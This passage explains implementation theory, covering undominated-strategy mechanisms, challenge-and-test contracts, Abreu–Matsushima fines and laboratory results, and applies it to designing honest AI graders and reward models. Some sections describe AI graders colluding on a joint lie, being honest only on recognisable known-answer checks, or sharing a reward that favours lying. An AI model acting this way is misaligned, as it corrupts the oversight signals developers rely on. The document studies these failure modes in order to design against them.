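Matthew Jackson objected to such constructions in 1992 and studied bounded mechanisms instead. In a bounded mechanism, every dominated strategy is dominated by at least one undominated strategy, which the player can use instead. Any mechanism with finitely many strategies is bounded.

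Carroll (2014), in *A Complexity Result for Undominated-Strategy Implementation*, describes how requiring mechanisms to be bounded limits a designer who assumes only that players avoid weakly dominated strategies, not that they reach an equilibrium. Jackson found that unbounded mechanisms can implement almost anything under this assumption. Bounded mechanisms can implement a rule with a single desired outcome in each case only if some mechanism can also implement it in dominant strategies.

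Rules that accept several outcomes give the designer more room, but they may require huge mechanisms. Carroll proves that for any number, some rule needs at least that many strategies per player, even with two players who each have two possible sets of preferences. The designer can't just delete the strategies that nobody would use, because deleting them can mean that another strategy is no longer dominated.

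A designer who does assume equilibrium can achieve more with a bounded mechanism. Maskin and Sjostrom describe a 1994 example by Jackson, Palfrey and Srivastava in which two people divide a stock of goods. Each person normally reports both people's preferences. A person gets their intended share if their report of the other's preferences matches the other's own report, and nothing if it doesn't. A person can instead name two possible allocations. That person then gets nothing, and the other person gets their part of whichever allocation is better for them according to the preferences they reported for themselves.

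Naming allocations is a dominated strategy because it always leaves whoever does it with nothing. Yet it provides the only reason to be honest about one's own preferences, since that part of the report affects what one gets only when allocations are named. Maskin and Sjostrom find this disturbing. Kartik and colleagues add that the result depends on the order in which we delete dominated strategies. If we delete naming allocations first, lying about one's own preferences no longer makes one worse off, and truth-telling is no longer the only strategy left.

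The planner's mechanism has a related weakness. When the office is moving, Sam has a reason to choose left only if Rita might choose bottom. Once he is sure that she will choose top, both columns give the park, so he might as well choose right. But then Rita would rather choose bottom and get her café. Kartik and colleagues show that this problem is general. Suppose truth-telling is the only strategy left after repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies, and players still have a strict reason to be honest once they know that everyone else will be. Then the rule must satisfy a small variation of monotonicity. If a rule violates this condition, players who understand the solution have no strict reason to stick to it.

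### A report, a challenge and a test

Another way to remove bad equilibria is to have the players move one after another. Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, studied mechanisms with several stages, assuming that players reach a subgame-perfect equilibrium. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which each player's strategy is still a best response from every later point in the game, including points the players never reach. To find one, we start with the last move and work backward.

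In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues tested a mechanism of this kind for a buyer and a seller. The seller will deliver a good worth either 70 or 20 to the buyer. Both will know which, but no court could verify it. They want the price to be half the value, so 35 or 10. This rule is not monotonic either. When the value rises from 20 to 70, buying at 10 becomes more attractive to the buyer and no less attractive to the seller, so a monotonic rule would still have to allow a price of 10.

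The contract has three stages:

1. The buyer announces "high" or "low". If the seller doesn't object, they trade at 35 or 10.
2. The seller may challenge the announcement. The buyer then pays a fine of 25 and receives a counter-offer, which is to buy the good at 75 after announcing "high" or at 25 after announcing "low".
3. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives the counter-offer price and the buyer's fine. If the buyer refuses, there is no trade, and the seller also pays a fine of 25.

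The table gives the payoffs, with the buyer's first.

| | Good worth 70 | Good worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| "High", no challenge | 35, 35 | −15, 35 |
| "High", challenge, buyer accepts | −30, 100 | −80, 100 |
| "High", challenge, buyer refuses | −25, −25 | −25, −25 |
| "Low", no challenge | 60, 10 | 10, 10 |
| "Low", challenge, buyer accepts | 20, 50 | −30, 50 |
| "Low", challenge, buyer refuses | −25, −25 | −25, −25 |

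Suppose the good is worth 70 and the buyer has announced "low". If the seller challenges, the buyer does better by accepting the counter-offer (20) than by refusing it (−25). The seller can foresee this, so challenging brings the seller 50 and staying silent only 10. The buyer can foresee the challenge, so the buyer expects 20 from lying and 35 from telling the truth, and therefore announces "high". The seller won't challenge a truthful announcement, because the buyer would refuse the counter-offer and the seller would lose 25.

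The counter-offer works as a test because its price lies between the two possible values. A buyer will pay 25 for something worth 70 but not for something worth 20, so the buyer's choice shows whether the challenge was justified.

If we required only Nash equilibrium, lying would still be an equilibrium. The buyer could announce "low" for a good worth 70 and plan to refuse any counter-offer. A seller who expected this would not challenge the lie, and the buyer would get 60. But the buyer would not carry out the threat, since refusing would leave them 45 worse off than accepting. Lying and planning to accept also weakly dominates lying and planning to refuse, because it is never worse and is better if the seller challenges.

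Moore and Repullo show that with three or more players and at least one private good, such as money, stage mechanisms can implement almost any rule. Under reasonable conditions, two players are enough and at most three stages are needed. Their general mechanisms are much more complicated than the buyer's contract because players move simultaneously within a stage.

Maskin and Sjostrom give a two-stage version for two players who care about money. Both players announce the state. If they agree, the designer carries out the outcome desired in that state. If they disagree, one of them pays a large fine and then chooses between two outcomes, which the designer has selected so that the choice reveals whose announcement was right. The other player gets a bonus if the choice confirms their announcement and pays a fine if it doesn't. The designer can construct this test only if, for every pair of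 states, at least one player ranks some two outcomes differently in the two states.

These contracts also rely on waste, because when the buyer refuses a counter-offer, the good goes unused even if the buyer values it. If the two parties can renegotiate at that point, the punishment may no longer work. Maskin and Sjostrom note that when renegotiation always leaves a fixed total to share, the players are effectively playing a zero-sum game, and solution concepts stricter than Nash equilibrium don't help. A developer who controls the rewards can avoid this problem as long as the AI systems can't compensate each other outside the game.

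### Slight uncertainty brings the lie back

So far, we have assumed that everyone knows the state for certain and knows that the others know it. Chung and Ely ask what happens if this is only nearly true.

Suppose Sam is almost sure that his office is staying but sees a tiny chance that it is moving. Rita may know more than he does, and she could plan to choose top if the office is staying and bottom if it is moving. Against that plan, left is strictly better for Sam, because the columns give the same result if the office is staying, and left gets him the car park he would need if it is moving. Left is therefore no longer dominated, whether or not Sam believes Rita has this plan and however small the chance that the office is moving. Top and left is then an undominated equilibrium again, and the planner gets a park when a café was wanted.

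Chung and Ely prove that no mechanism avoids this problem if players are never indifferent between outcomes that affect them differently. Under that condition, only monotonic rules can be fully implemented in undominated Nash equilibrium when the implementation must withstand small doubts about the state, so the stronger solution concept no longer makes any additional rules implementable.

The theorem has an important exception: if players are unsure only about each other's preferences and never about their own, a dominated strategy stays dominated. The exception doesn't cover Sam, because he doesn't quite know what he himself will want. Chung and Ely argue that such uncertainty about one's own preferences is realistic in contracts. For example, an employer's attitude to risk may depend on future profits, which depend on how hard an employee has worked, and the employee knows more about that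 than the employer does.

Aghion, Fudenberg and three colleagues showed in 2012 that sequential mechanisms have a similar weakness. In the buyer's contract, suppose each side gets a separate signal of the good's value that has a small chance of being wrong, and both act truthfully on their signals. A buyer with a low signal announces "low" and is challenged. A truthful seller would challenge only after a high signal, so one of the two signals must be wrong. Each is equally likely to be wrong, so the buyer now expects the good to be worth 45 and accepts the counter-offer at 25. But then a seller with a low signal also gains by challenging, earning 50 instead of 10. Truthful play by both sides is therefore not an equilibrium.

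Making the signals more accurate doesn't help. Even if each were wrong only once in a million, a buyer who learned that the two signals conflicted would still face even odds about which was wrong. The noisy game again has an equilibrium in which buyers lie and sellers stay silent because they expect buyers to refuse a counter-offer.

### What people did in the laboratory

Aghion and colleagues had 348 students at the University of Melbourne play the buyer's contract in 16 sessions. Each student played 20 rounds in the same role, buyer or seller, with changing partners. The good was a container of 20 colored balls, and each side saw one ball drawn from it. In ten rounds, the container worth 70 held only red balls and the container worth 20 only blue ones, so the color revealed the container's value. In the other ten, one or two of the 20 balls had the wrong color, which made the signals 95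 or 90 percent accurate.

The last two stages worked almost as the theory predicts. With perfect signals, sellers challenged 93.4 percent of lies and fewer than 5 percent of truthful announcements. Buyers accepted over 90 percent of counter-offers after lying and refused all of them after telling the truth about a high value. Yet buyers who saw a red ball announced "low" 30.8 percent of the time overall and about a quarter of the time in the last four rounds.

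A follow-up with 90 people offers an explanation. The researchers paid buyers for accurately estimating how likely a challenge was. On average, buyers put the chance of a challenge at 30.4 percent after a truthful "high" and 58.7 percent after a lie, but the actual rates were 9.1 and 85.0 percent. A buyer with those average beliefs would expect to earn about 17 points by telling the truth and 37 by lying, while the actual rates give about 30 for the truth and 26 for a lie. Most buyers didn't believe that honesty earned more. Even among the honest announcements, 73 percent came from buyers who expected to earn more by lying, so much of the honesty in the experiment came from the buyers' own scruples.

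About a quarter of buyers also had no chance to correct their beliefs, because they lied in each of the last ten rounds of the follow-up and so never saw what happened after a truthful announcement. AI systems that learn from reward could get stuck in a similar way. If a model playing the seller has stopped challenging, a model playing the buyer gets no practice at answering counter-offers. Nothing in its training then makes it accept them, although backward induction starts by assuming that it will.

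Adding noise to the signals raised the rate of lying after a red ball to 45.9 percent with 5 percent noise and 52.2 percent with 10 percent noise. Additional sessions with only 1 percent noise produced about as many lies as those with 5 percent. Sellers who had seen a blue ball challenged about a fifth of "low" announcements when the signals were noisy, compared with one in twenty when the signals were perfect.

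A simpler contract, in which sellers could not challenge a "high" announcement, did better because buyers who truthfully announced "high" no longer risked a challenge. In the second half of those sessions, the rate of lying was 7.1 percent with perfect signals and 27.0 percent with 10 percent noise. This simplification works only because the seller's preferences don't depend on the state, so the designer needs only the buyer to be honest.

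Large fines can also undermine a mechanism by making people angry. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that people retaliated against legitimate challenges, which undermined the mechanism. They then designed a more robust mechanism to account for this, and it achieved high rates of truth-telling. Aghion and colleagues had chosen their payoffs to avoid retaliation. A buyer who refused a counter-offer out of spite gave up 45 points to destroy 75 of the seller's, or 60 cents for each dollar destroyed. Estimates from related experiments suggest that people will pay only 17 to 46 cents.

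### One player decides and the other has nothing to lose

Kartik and colleagues instead rule out strictly dominated strategies, which stay dominated when a little uncertainty is added. Their mechanism needs two players, at least one of whom slightly prefers to tell the truth. Both announce the state, but only player 1's announcement determines the outcome. If the announcements differ, only player 1 pays a fine.

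Suppose two graders, A and B, both know whether an answer is correct. If the company approves the answer, A gets 10 and B gets 6. If the company rejects it, A gets 4 and B gets 2. The company approves the answer if A reports that it is correct. A pays a fine of 8 if the two reports differ, and B gains 0.5 from an honest report. The table gives the payoffs for an incorrect answer, with A's first.

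| | B reports "incorrect" | B reports "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| A reports "incorrect" | 4, 2.5 | −4, 2 |
| A reports "correct" | 2, 6.5 | 10, 6 |

In the first round of deletion, we compare B's two columns. Whatever A does, B gets 0.5 more by reporting "incorrect", so B's lie is strictly dominated and we delete it. In the second round, only the left column remains. A now gets 4 from the truth and 2 from the lie, so we delete A's lie too. Both graders report the truth, and the company rejects the answer. If the answer is correct, the same two steps lead both graders to report the truth, and the company approves it.

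Without the extra 0.5, both graders could report "correct" for an incorrect answer and earn 10 and 6. Neither would gain by changing its report alone, so this would be a bad equilibrium. The bonus removes it, even though B scores much higher when the answer is approved, because B's report doesn't affect the verdict. If B made the decision, it would lose 4 points by honestly reporting an incorrect answer, and a 0.5 bonus would be far too small to make up for that.

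The mechanism also avoids the earlier result that no reward scheme can separate truth from a consistent lie when preferences are the same in every state. B's preferences now depend on the state, because each state has a different honest report.

Kartik and colleagues prove that this works for any rule with one desired outcome per state, provided the designer can punish one player without affecting the other, a condition they call separable punishment. Fines satisfy it if they are large enough, which here means more than the 6 points A could gain from a wrongful approval. When goods are being divided, the designer can take away one person's share and leave the other's alone.

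B doesn't have to think about A, and A only has to expect that B won't choose a strictly dominated strategy. Two rounds of deleting dominated strategies are enough, whereas some mechanisms with small fines need many. The argument still holds when players randomize, and the mechanism doesn't use an integer game.

### Supplying the honesty bonus in training

The company can't assume that a trained grader prefers honesty, so it would have to create that preference with rewards. It could mix in questions whose answers it already knows. If one question in fifty is a known one and B earns 25 points for reporting on it correctly, honesty is worth an average of 0.5 points on every question that B can't tell apart from the known ones.

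This bonus can be much smaller than the one that made random checks work for two graders rewarded for agreeing. B gives up no agreement reward when it contradicts A, so in theory any positive bonus is enough. In practice, the bonus has to be large enough for the learning algorithm to detect. B's reward also varies with A's verdicts, which could mask a small bonus. The company can prevent that by not rewarding B for verdicts at all.

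Making sure that B's honesty carries over to questions without known answers is harder. If B can recognize the known-answer questions, perhaps because they are easier or older, it can be honest on those and do anything on the rest. The known answers must also be right. If the people who wrote them repeatedly made the same mistake, B learns to repeat it, and A is then penalized for being correct.

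B's honest errors matter less, as long as A can't predict them. Suppose B is wrong with probability e. When an answer is incorrect, A gets 4 − 8e on average for telling the truth and 10 − 8(1 − e) = 2 + 8e for lying. Telling the truth earns A more if e is below one eighth. With a fine of t instead of 8, the condition is t > 6 / (1 − 2e), so a larger fine can make up for a less accurate B as long as B is right more than half the time. But if A can tell when B will be wrong, a large enough fine gives A a reason to copy the mistake.

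The company also has to keep the two graders' interests separate. If they both lie about an incorrect answer, they earn 10 and 6 points instead of 4 and 2.5, so A must have no way to reward B for a false report, for example in a later round. If one network plays both roles and learns from the combined reward, it can't be punished in one role separately from the other, and it gets 16 points for the joint lie and 6.5 for honesty.

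### When robust rules leave the players a better equilibrium

Brown, Park and Velez (2026), in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, study a case where a designer has to rely on honesty because incentives alone can't do the job. An employer assigns work and pay to two workers. Each is a beginner or an expert, and only the worker knows which. The employer wants to pay experts more and give them the delicate work, and to split the work evenly between workers of equal skill. If the employer simply asks the workers for their skill levels and follows this rule, a worker's payoffs are:

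| | Partner reports "beginner" | Partner reports "expert" |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner reports "beginner" | 2 | 4 |
| Beginner reports "expert" | 2 | 4 |
| Expert reports "beginner" | 1 | 0 |
| Expert reports "expert" | 2 | 4 |

Honesty is a dominant strategy for both types, but claiming to be an expert is also dominant for a beginner, who never loses by it. Every worker gets 4 if everyone claims to be an expert, whereas if everyone is honest, two beginners paired together get only 2 each, and an expert paired with a beginner also gets only 2. The workers therefore have good reason to prefer the dishonest equilibrium.

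Brown and colleagues show that a more elaborate mechanism cannot remove the bad equilibrium if the employer wants the mechanism to be robust, meaning that it works whatever the workers believe about each other. A robust mechanism needs an ex post equilibrium, in which each worker's strategy is a best response whatever the other's skill turns out to be. Their proposition, which they credit to a 1985 paper by Repullo, is that every mechanism with an ex post equilibrium that gives the employer's preferred outcomes also has one that gives the workers' preferred outcomes.

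The proof supposes that, in any such mechanism, every beginner behaves as an expert would in the good equilibrium. Each worker then faces a partner who behaves just like a real expert in that equilibrium. The best response to such a partner is to behave according to one's true skill, which for a beginner leads to the same outcome as honestly reporting "beginner" in the simple mechanism. The table shows that claiming to be an expert is just as good for the beginner, so imitating an expert is also a best response and the workers' equilibrium survives.

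To do better, the employer needs workers who care about something other than pay. Brown and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 90 papers, with about 40,000 participants in 47 countries, in which people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. They then tested whether a mechanism could make use of this, in an experiment with 159 participants in 14 sessions at Texas A&M University. A third person in each group earned less when workers misreported their skill.

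In some sessions, workers chose between options with neutral names such as "Option A". In others, they had to type a sentence such as "I am an expert", which made a false report an explicit lie. The researchers also varied whether workers had a third option, equivalent to leaving the question blank. If a partner chose this third option, a beginner who claimed to be an expert earned 2 instead of 4, so the false claim became weakly dominated. The table shows the percentage of beginners' choices that were truthful.

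| | Neutral names | Typed statements |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | 20.2 | 65.2 |
| Three options | 26.5 | 51.1 |

Typed statements made the workers' preferred equilibrium 38 to 39 percentage points less common than with two neutrally named options. Adding the third option with neutral names reduced its frequency by only 11 points, which was not statistically significant. This is weak support for relying on players to avoid weakly dominated strategies, although playing the dominated strategy cost very little here. Partners chose the third option less than 5 percent of the time, so a false claim cost a beginner less than ten cents on average.

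For a model that only maximizes reward, a typed statement and "Option A" are the same move. The wording could matter for a model that has learned to avoid false statements, but that honesty would have to come from its earlier training.

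## Virtual implementation: accepting a small chance of the wrong outcome

Maskin's theorem limits the designer to monotonic rules, and most ways around it depend on fragile assumptions about how players behave. Virtual implementation requires the desired outcome only with probability close to one. This lets mechanisms implement almost any rule, even if players can only be relied on to avoid strictly dominated strategies.

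### Close enough to the rule

Suppose the designer can choose at random from a finite list B of basic outcomes, such as a park, a car park and a café. The designer then picks a lottery, which gives each outcome in B a probability. Maskin and Sjostrom call two rules ε-close if, in every state, we can pair off the lotteries the rules accept so that the two in each pair are less than ε apart. A rule F is virtually implementable if, for every ε > 0, some mechanism fully implements a rule that is ε-close to F. Every equilibrium then gives the desired outcome with probability near one, and the remaining risk comes from the designer's own random draw.

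Hitoshi Matsushima in 1988, and Dilip Abreu and Arunava Sen in 1991, showed how much a planner can achieve by accepting a small chance of the wrong outcome. The town planner's rule illustrates why. It chooses a park if Sam's office is moving and a café if it is staying. The rule is not monotonic, because whether the office is moving affects only Sam's second choice, which is the car park if it is moving and the café if it is staying.

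Suppose that, instead of choosing a park for certain, the planner chooses a lottery with a 98 percent chance of a park, 1 percent of a café and 1 percent of a car park. A second lottery has the same chance of a park, but a 1.5 percent chance of a café and 0.5 percent of a car park. Sam prefers the first lottery if his office is moving and the second if it is staying. The first lottery therefore falls in Sam's ranking when the office is staying rather than moving, so monotonicity allows the planner to stop choosing it in that case.

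The same thing happens whenever a player's preferences change. For a player who maximizes expected utility, the lotteries exactly as good as a given one form a flat surface, and the change tilts this surface. If the given lottery puts some probability on every outcome, there are other lotteries on all sides of it, so some lottery that was no better than the given one always becomes better. An outcome chosen with certainty lies at a corner of the space of lotteries, where there may be no such lottery.

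No veto power also holds automatically. No player has a favorite among the lotteries that give every outcome some chance, because moving a little more probability to the player's favorite outcome always improves the lottery. Maskin's theorem then applies. As Maskin and Sjostrom state the virtual implementation result, it requires at least three players, none of whom is indifferent among all the outcomes. It also requires that whenever the desired outcome changes, some player's ranking of lotteries changes too. A change in the strength of a preference can be enough, since it affects which gambles a player will accept.

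Graders that want only reward still don't meet this condition, so tolerating occasional errors doesn't help the company.

### The Abreu–Matsushima mechanism

This proof still relies on Maskin's canonical mechanism, with its contest over numbers. Abreu and Matsushima avoided such contests in *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies* (1992). They proved that, with three or more players and very weak restrictions on preferences, a finite mechanism can virtually implement any rule that picks one outcome for each combination of preferences. Their solution concept is repeated removal of strictly dominated strategies. The result also covers mixed strategies, because a strictly dominated strategy is never a best response, even to players who choose at random.

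*Implementation, Verification, and Detection* (Matsushima, 2015) describes the basic design. Each player makes many announcements at once, the designer randomly draws one set of announcements to decide the outcome, and the first player to depart from a reference point pays a fine. In the 1992 mechanism, the reference point comes from early reports, which players have a strict incentive to make truthfully because the designer acts on them with a small probability.

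To see it work, add a third resident, Tess, who also knows whether Sam's office is moving. Suppose no resident would pay more than £1,000 to replace one use of the land with another, and that the difference between Sam's second and third choices is worth £600 to him. All three fill in their forms at the same time, under these rules:

1. Early report: Sam writes "moving" or "staying". With probability 2 percent, the planner ignores everything else and builds a car park if Sam wrote "moving" or a café if he wrote "staying".
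2. Pieces: each resident answers the question "moving or staying?" on 100 numbered lines. With the remaining 98 percent probability, the planner draws one line at random and follows the majority on that line, building a park for "moving" and a café for "staying".
3. Fines: the planner compares all the answers with Sam's early report. The resident who departs from it on the earliest line pays £10. If several residents are first on the same line, each of them pays. Every departing answer also costs a penny.

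In the general mechanism, all players make early reports about their own preferences. Here only Sam's preferences depend on the state, so only his early report is needed. The penny charge follows Matsushima's later version.

Suppose the office is staying. The first round of deletion removes every strategy in which Sam's early report is false. Telling the truth in that report earns him 2 percent of £600, or £12, and costs him at most £11 in fines, if all 100 of his answers contradict it. The early report affects nothing else, so a false one is strictly dominated whatever Sam writes on the lines.

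In the second round, everyone knows that the early report will be "staying", which makes a false answer on line 1 strictly dominated. If a resident plans to answer "moving" on line 1 and another resident does too, switching to the truth saves the £10 fine, because the other resident is then the first to depart. The switch can change the outcome only if the planner draws line 1, which has a probability of 0.98 percent, so it costs the resident at most £9.80. If neither of the others answers "moving", the majority on line 1 is "staying" either way, and the truth saves at least a penny.

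Once nobody lies on line 1, the earliest possible lie is on line 2, and the same argument rules that out. After 101 rounds, only complete honesty is left, and nobody pays a fine. If the office is staying, the planner is certain to build a café. If it is moving, there is a 98 percent chance of a park and a 2 percent chance of a car park, which the planner never wants.

The fine has to exceed the most that anyone could gain by changing the result on one line, which is £980 if there is only one line. A fine of £10 is enough with 100 lines, and £1 is enough with 1,000. Telling the truth in the early report must be worth more to Sam than all the fines he could face, so smaller fines let the planner act on that report less often. With 1,000 lines and a charge of a tenth of a penny for each departing answer, the fines add up to at most £2. If the planner acts on the early report 0.4 percent of the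 time, telling the truth in it is worth £2.40 to Sam, which is more than the fines.

### A dispute over long chains of reasoning

The small fine works only if each resident trusts the others to follow the argument through 101 rounds. Glazer and Rosenthal (1992), in *A Note on Abreu-Matsushima Mechanisms*, doubted that people would. In their game, two players each choose red or blue. Each gets a high payoff if both choose red, a lower one if both choose blue, and nothing if their choices differ. A planner who wants blue can split the game into many pieces and fine the first player to choose red. In theory, blue is then the only choice that survives on every piece. But red gives both players a higher payoff and is the focal choice, the one each naturally expects of the other. Glazer and Rosenthal suspected that players "would abandon the logic of iterated dominance in favor of the focal point".

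In *A response to Glazer and Rosenthal*, Abreu and Matsushima (1992) answered that conventional decision theory accepts this kind of step-by-step reasoning. Critics had pointed to paradoxes that arise from assuming that all players are rational and know this about one another. Abreu and Matsushima replied that these paradoxes don't apply when players move simultaneously, because no player sees another make an irrational move and has to interpret it.

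Sefton and Yavaş (1996), in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms*, pointed out that the two sides were speculating about what people would do in an experiment, and ran one at Pennsylvania State University. In their version, matching reds paid each player 480 points in total and matching blues 240, spread evenly over the pieces. The player who chose red on the earlier piece was fined 90 points, and both were fined if they first chose it on the same piece. Ninety people took part in three sessions of 30, one each with 4, 8 and 12 pieces. They played one practice round and 14 paid rounds, always with a new partner.

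A fine of 90 exceeds 480 divided by the number of pieces when there are six or more pieces, so the theory predicted blue throughout with 8 or 12 pieces but made no firm prediction with 4. The results were almost the reverse. In the last seven rounds with 8 or 12 pieces, only about one sequence in thirty was entirely blue. With 4 pieces, 29 of the 30 people chose blue throughout in the last round.

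In all three sessions, people typically chose blue three or four times and then switched to red for the rest. Sefton and Yavaş interpret this as a limit of about four steps of reasoning. Four steps cover all of a four-piece game but only a third of a twelve-piece game, so adding pieces made the mechanism less effective.

The fine also leaves the bad outcome more profitable. Two players who choose red throughout earn 390 each after paying the fine, compared with 240 each for choosing blue throughout. Each could earn more by delaying their first red a little, but if both kept delaying until they chose only blue, both would earn less.

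In a second experiment with another 90 people, blue paid both players more but red was safer. The planner and the players now wanted the same thing, and the fine was again large enough with 8 or 12 pieces. With 8 pieces, 11 of 30 people chose blue throughout in the first round, but nobody did by the last. With 12 pieces, 38 percent of all sequences were entirely blue. More pieces helped in this comparison, but most people still didn't do what the theory predicted.

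Practice helped more in a later study. Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002), in *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction*, used ten pieces and a fine of 50 in a similar game, with 17 rounds, three of them for practice. None of the 43 pairs reached the predicted outcome in the first paid round, but 30 percent did in the last. In the last seven rounds, the predicted outcome occurred in 59 percent of games in one session and in none in two others. Only 5 percent of the strategies people used were dominated from the start. A version in which players moved in turn did no better, with 18 percent reaching the predicted outcome in the last round.

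AI systems in training might get further, since they play far more than 17 rounds and can learn to drop one lie at a time without reasoning about the whole chain. But each step has to change the reward by enough for the learning algorithm to detect. In the planner's mechanism, a truthful answer on the decisive line may gain a resident as little as 21 pence if another resident lies there, and a penny if nobody else does, while the draw can change the resident's payoff by up to £1,000. Splitting the decision into more pieces lets the designer use a smaller fine but also weakens this signal.

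Arya, Glover and Young (1995), in *Virtual Implementation in Separable Bayesian Environments Using Simple Mechanisms*, identify separability conditions under which two rounds of removing strictly dominated strategies are enough. Their mechanisms also use a small set of messages that doesn't grow when the designer wants a closer approximation.

### Getting the exact outcome back

The planner risks an unwanted car park only to give Sam a reason to make a truthful early report. Later researchers looked for other ways to provide that reason.

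Abreu and Matsushima (1994), in *Exact Implementation*, showed that with three or more players, a finite mechanism with arbitrarily small fines can exactly implement any rule that has one desired outcome per state. The result relies on a more demanding solution concept, repeated removal of weakly dominated strategies, which makes small doubts about the state a problem again.

Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima*, instead keep Nash equilibrium and accept the monotonicity requirement. They prove that, with lotteries and money payments, a finite mechanism can exactly implement a rule with one desired outcome per state, in all mixed-strategy equilibria, if and only if the rule is monotonic. The mechanism uses no contests over numbers, and nobody pays anything in equilibrium. The result still holds when participants are slightly unsure of the state.

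In their mechanism, each player reports their own preferences and, separately, everyone's. If the reports about everyone agree and nobody's report of their own preferences counts as a challenge, the designer carries out the outcome the reports call for. Otherwise, with some probability, the designer runs a lottery that makes honesty about one's own preferences strictly best. Disagreement therefore makes each player truthful about their own preferences, and payments then make the other players' reports about that player match. Chen and colleagues show that all the reports about everyone must agree in every equilibrium. If the players agreed on a lie that led to the wrong outcome, monotonicity would give one of them a reason to challenge it. Players only have to believe that the designer would run the lottery, so the designer never runs it in equilibrium.

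Matsushima's 2015 mechanism relies on a fact that becomes public after the decision. Suppose several players stand in a row behind a dummy player. Each has a number from 1 to 3, and everyone knows that neighbors never have the same number. The real players each see only their own number and report it before learning anyone else's. Only the dummy player's number will become public. If the first real player lies, the false report might match the public number and expose the lie, so the first player tells the truth. A lie by the second player might then match the first player's report, so the second player also tells the truth, and so on down the row. Matsushima uses the public fact and these reports as the reference point, and gets the intended outcome exactly with tiny fines.

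A single check can thus keep a whole row of players honest, including those whose reports it can't test directly. This fails if neighbors can compare numbers before reporting, because they can then choose lies that don't conflict.

### When the players know different things

In most of these mechanisms, all the players know the state by the time they make their main reports. If each player has private information instead, a designer who relies on removing strictly dominated strategies needs a rule that meets two further conditions. The rule must be incentive compatible, meaning that telling the truth is a best response when everyone else tells the truth, and it must satisfy measurability. *A New Necessary Condition for Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies* (Kunimoto and Serrano, 2010) credits both conditions to Abreu and Matsushima.

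A player's type is everything the player privately knows and wants. Measurability allows a rule to treat two types differently only if the designer can tell them apart by their preferences. The designer first offers each player choices that don't depend on the other players' types, and separates the types that would choose differently. Next, the offers may also depend on the distinctions found so far, which may separate more types. The process continues until a step finds no new distinctions, and the rule may use only those already found.

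If two graders each form an imperfect opinion of an answer and want only reward, a grader that found an error would make the same choices in the first step as one that didn't. The process stops there without separating any types, and the only measurable rules are those that ignore the graders. So without outside information, no finite mechanism can produce even approximately correct verdicts by removing strictly dominated strategies.

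This changes if the company will later verify some of A's answers and can pay rewards that depend on the result. If A found an error, it will prefer to bet that the check will find one too, so the first step separates A's types. B's opinion is evidence about A's, so B's types would bet differently on A's report, and the second step separates them. The rule can now depend on both graders' opinions even though the company never checks B.

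Kunimoto and Serrano add the condition that, when all players have the same preferences, no joint lie may give them a better result than honesty does. If one did, the players' favorite joint strategy would survive every round of deletion, because each player's part in it is a best response to the others' parts. The condition applies to both exact and approximate implementation by any finite mechanism. AI systems that share a single reward have identical preferences, so the developer can't use such a mechanism to rule out a joint lie that raises the shared reward above what honesty earns. The fine for the first departure doesn't help here, because it works only when each player would rather another player paid it.

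Measurability assumes the designer knows how each type's beliefs depend on its information. Bergemann and Morris asked what a designer can achieve without this knowledge, when the mechanism must work whatever the players believe about one another. Artemov, Kunimoto and Serrano (2007), in *Robust Virtual Implementation with Incomplete Information*, describe the resulting conditions as very restrictive. Honesty must be a best response whatever the others' types are, and outside special cases only a rule that always picks the same outcome satisfies this.

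Artemov and colleagues reach a much more favorable result by letting the designer ask players what probabilities they assign to one another's types. They assume the possible answers form a finite list that all the players know. If there are at least three outcomes, a mechanism can virtually implement almost any incentive-compatible rule, whatever the players believe about one another's beliefs. The disagreement is about how much a designer can reasonably assume. Artemov and colleagues consider simple probability judgments a modest request, since people make them when they buy insurance. For newly trained AI systems, a developer would have to work out which beliefs belong on the list.

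### What a small error can cost in AI training

An error of at most ε can still be harmful, because ε limits how often the wrong outcome occurs but not how bad it is. The planner's 2 percent risk is entirely a risk of getting a car park, which the planner wants in neither state.

Whether a developer can tolerate this risk depends on what the mechanism is used for. If it assigns labels to training examples, one random error in 10,000 will usually do little damage because the other labels outweigh it, so the average error is a sensible measure. But if it controls whether an AI agent may delete a database, each error has its own consequences. Suppose a wrongful refusal does 1 unit of harm and a wrongful deletion does a million. A one-in-10,000 chance of wrongful deletion then means an average of 100 units of harm per decision, far more than refusing every request, which does at most 1.

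In virtual implementation, the designer's random draw causes the errors, so the players can't choose when they happen. A trained system with a low average error lacks this protection, since its few errors may all fall on the cases that matter most. The same concern applies to debate, where the safety case has to specify how many errors the intended use can tolerate.

The designer can also make the rare outcome less harmful. The planner could always use Sam's early report to choose him a small gift, such as a parking permit if he wrote "moving" or café vouchers if he wrote "staying", instead of sometimes acting on the report. If the right gift is worth at least £12 more to him than the wrong one, he has the same reason to be honest, and what happens to the land no longer depends on the early report. For AI graders, the equivalent is a reward based on a verified answer. In both cases, the designer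 needs something harmless that the player values differently in different states.

If no harmless choice of this kind exists, the designer can't avoid the risk by promising a random draw and then undoing bad results. Once Sam expects the planner to cancel the car park, his early report no longer affects what he gets, and the planner loses the reference point for all the other answers. A developer should therefore include in the lottery only outcomes it is prepared to carry out.

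## Reward models and verifiers trained alongside the policy

Implementation theory assumes that the designer writes the rules once and the players adapt to them. Reward modeling often departs from this, because developers keep retraining the model that hands out the rewards. The loop has four steps:

1. The policy, as researchers call the model in training, writes two answers to each prompt.
2. People choose the answer they prefer.
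3. Developers fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score, so that the scores predict people's choices.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that it earns higher scores.

In step 3, developers often assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer y to answer y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y ≻ y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

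People are predicted to split evenly between two answers with equal scores, and to choose the higher-scoring answer 80 percent of the time when it leads by 1.39 points. In step 4, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, typically the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, which measures how much their probability distributions differ.

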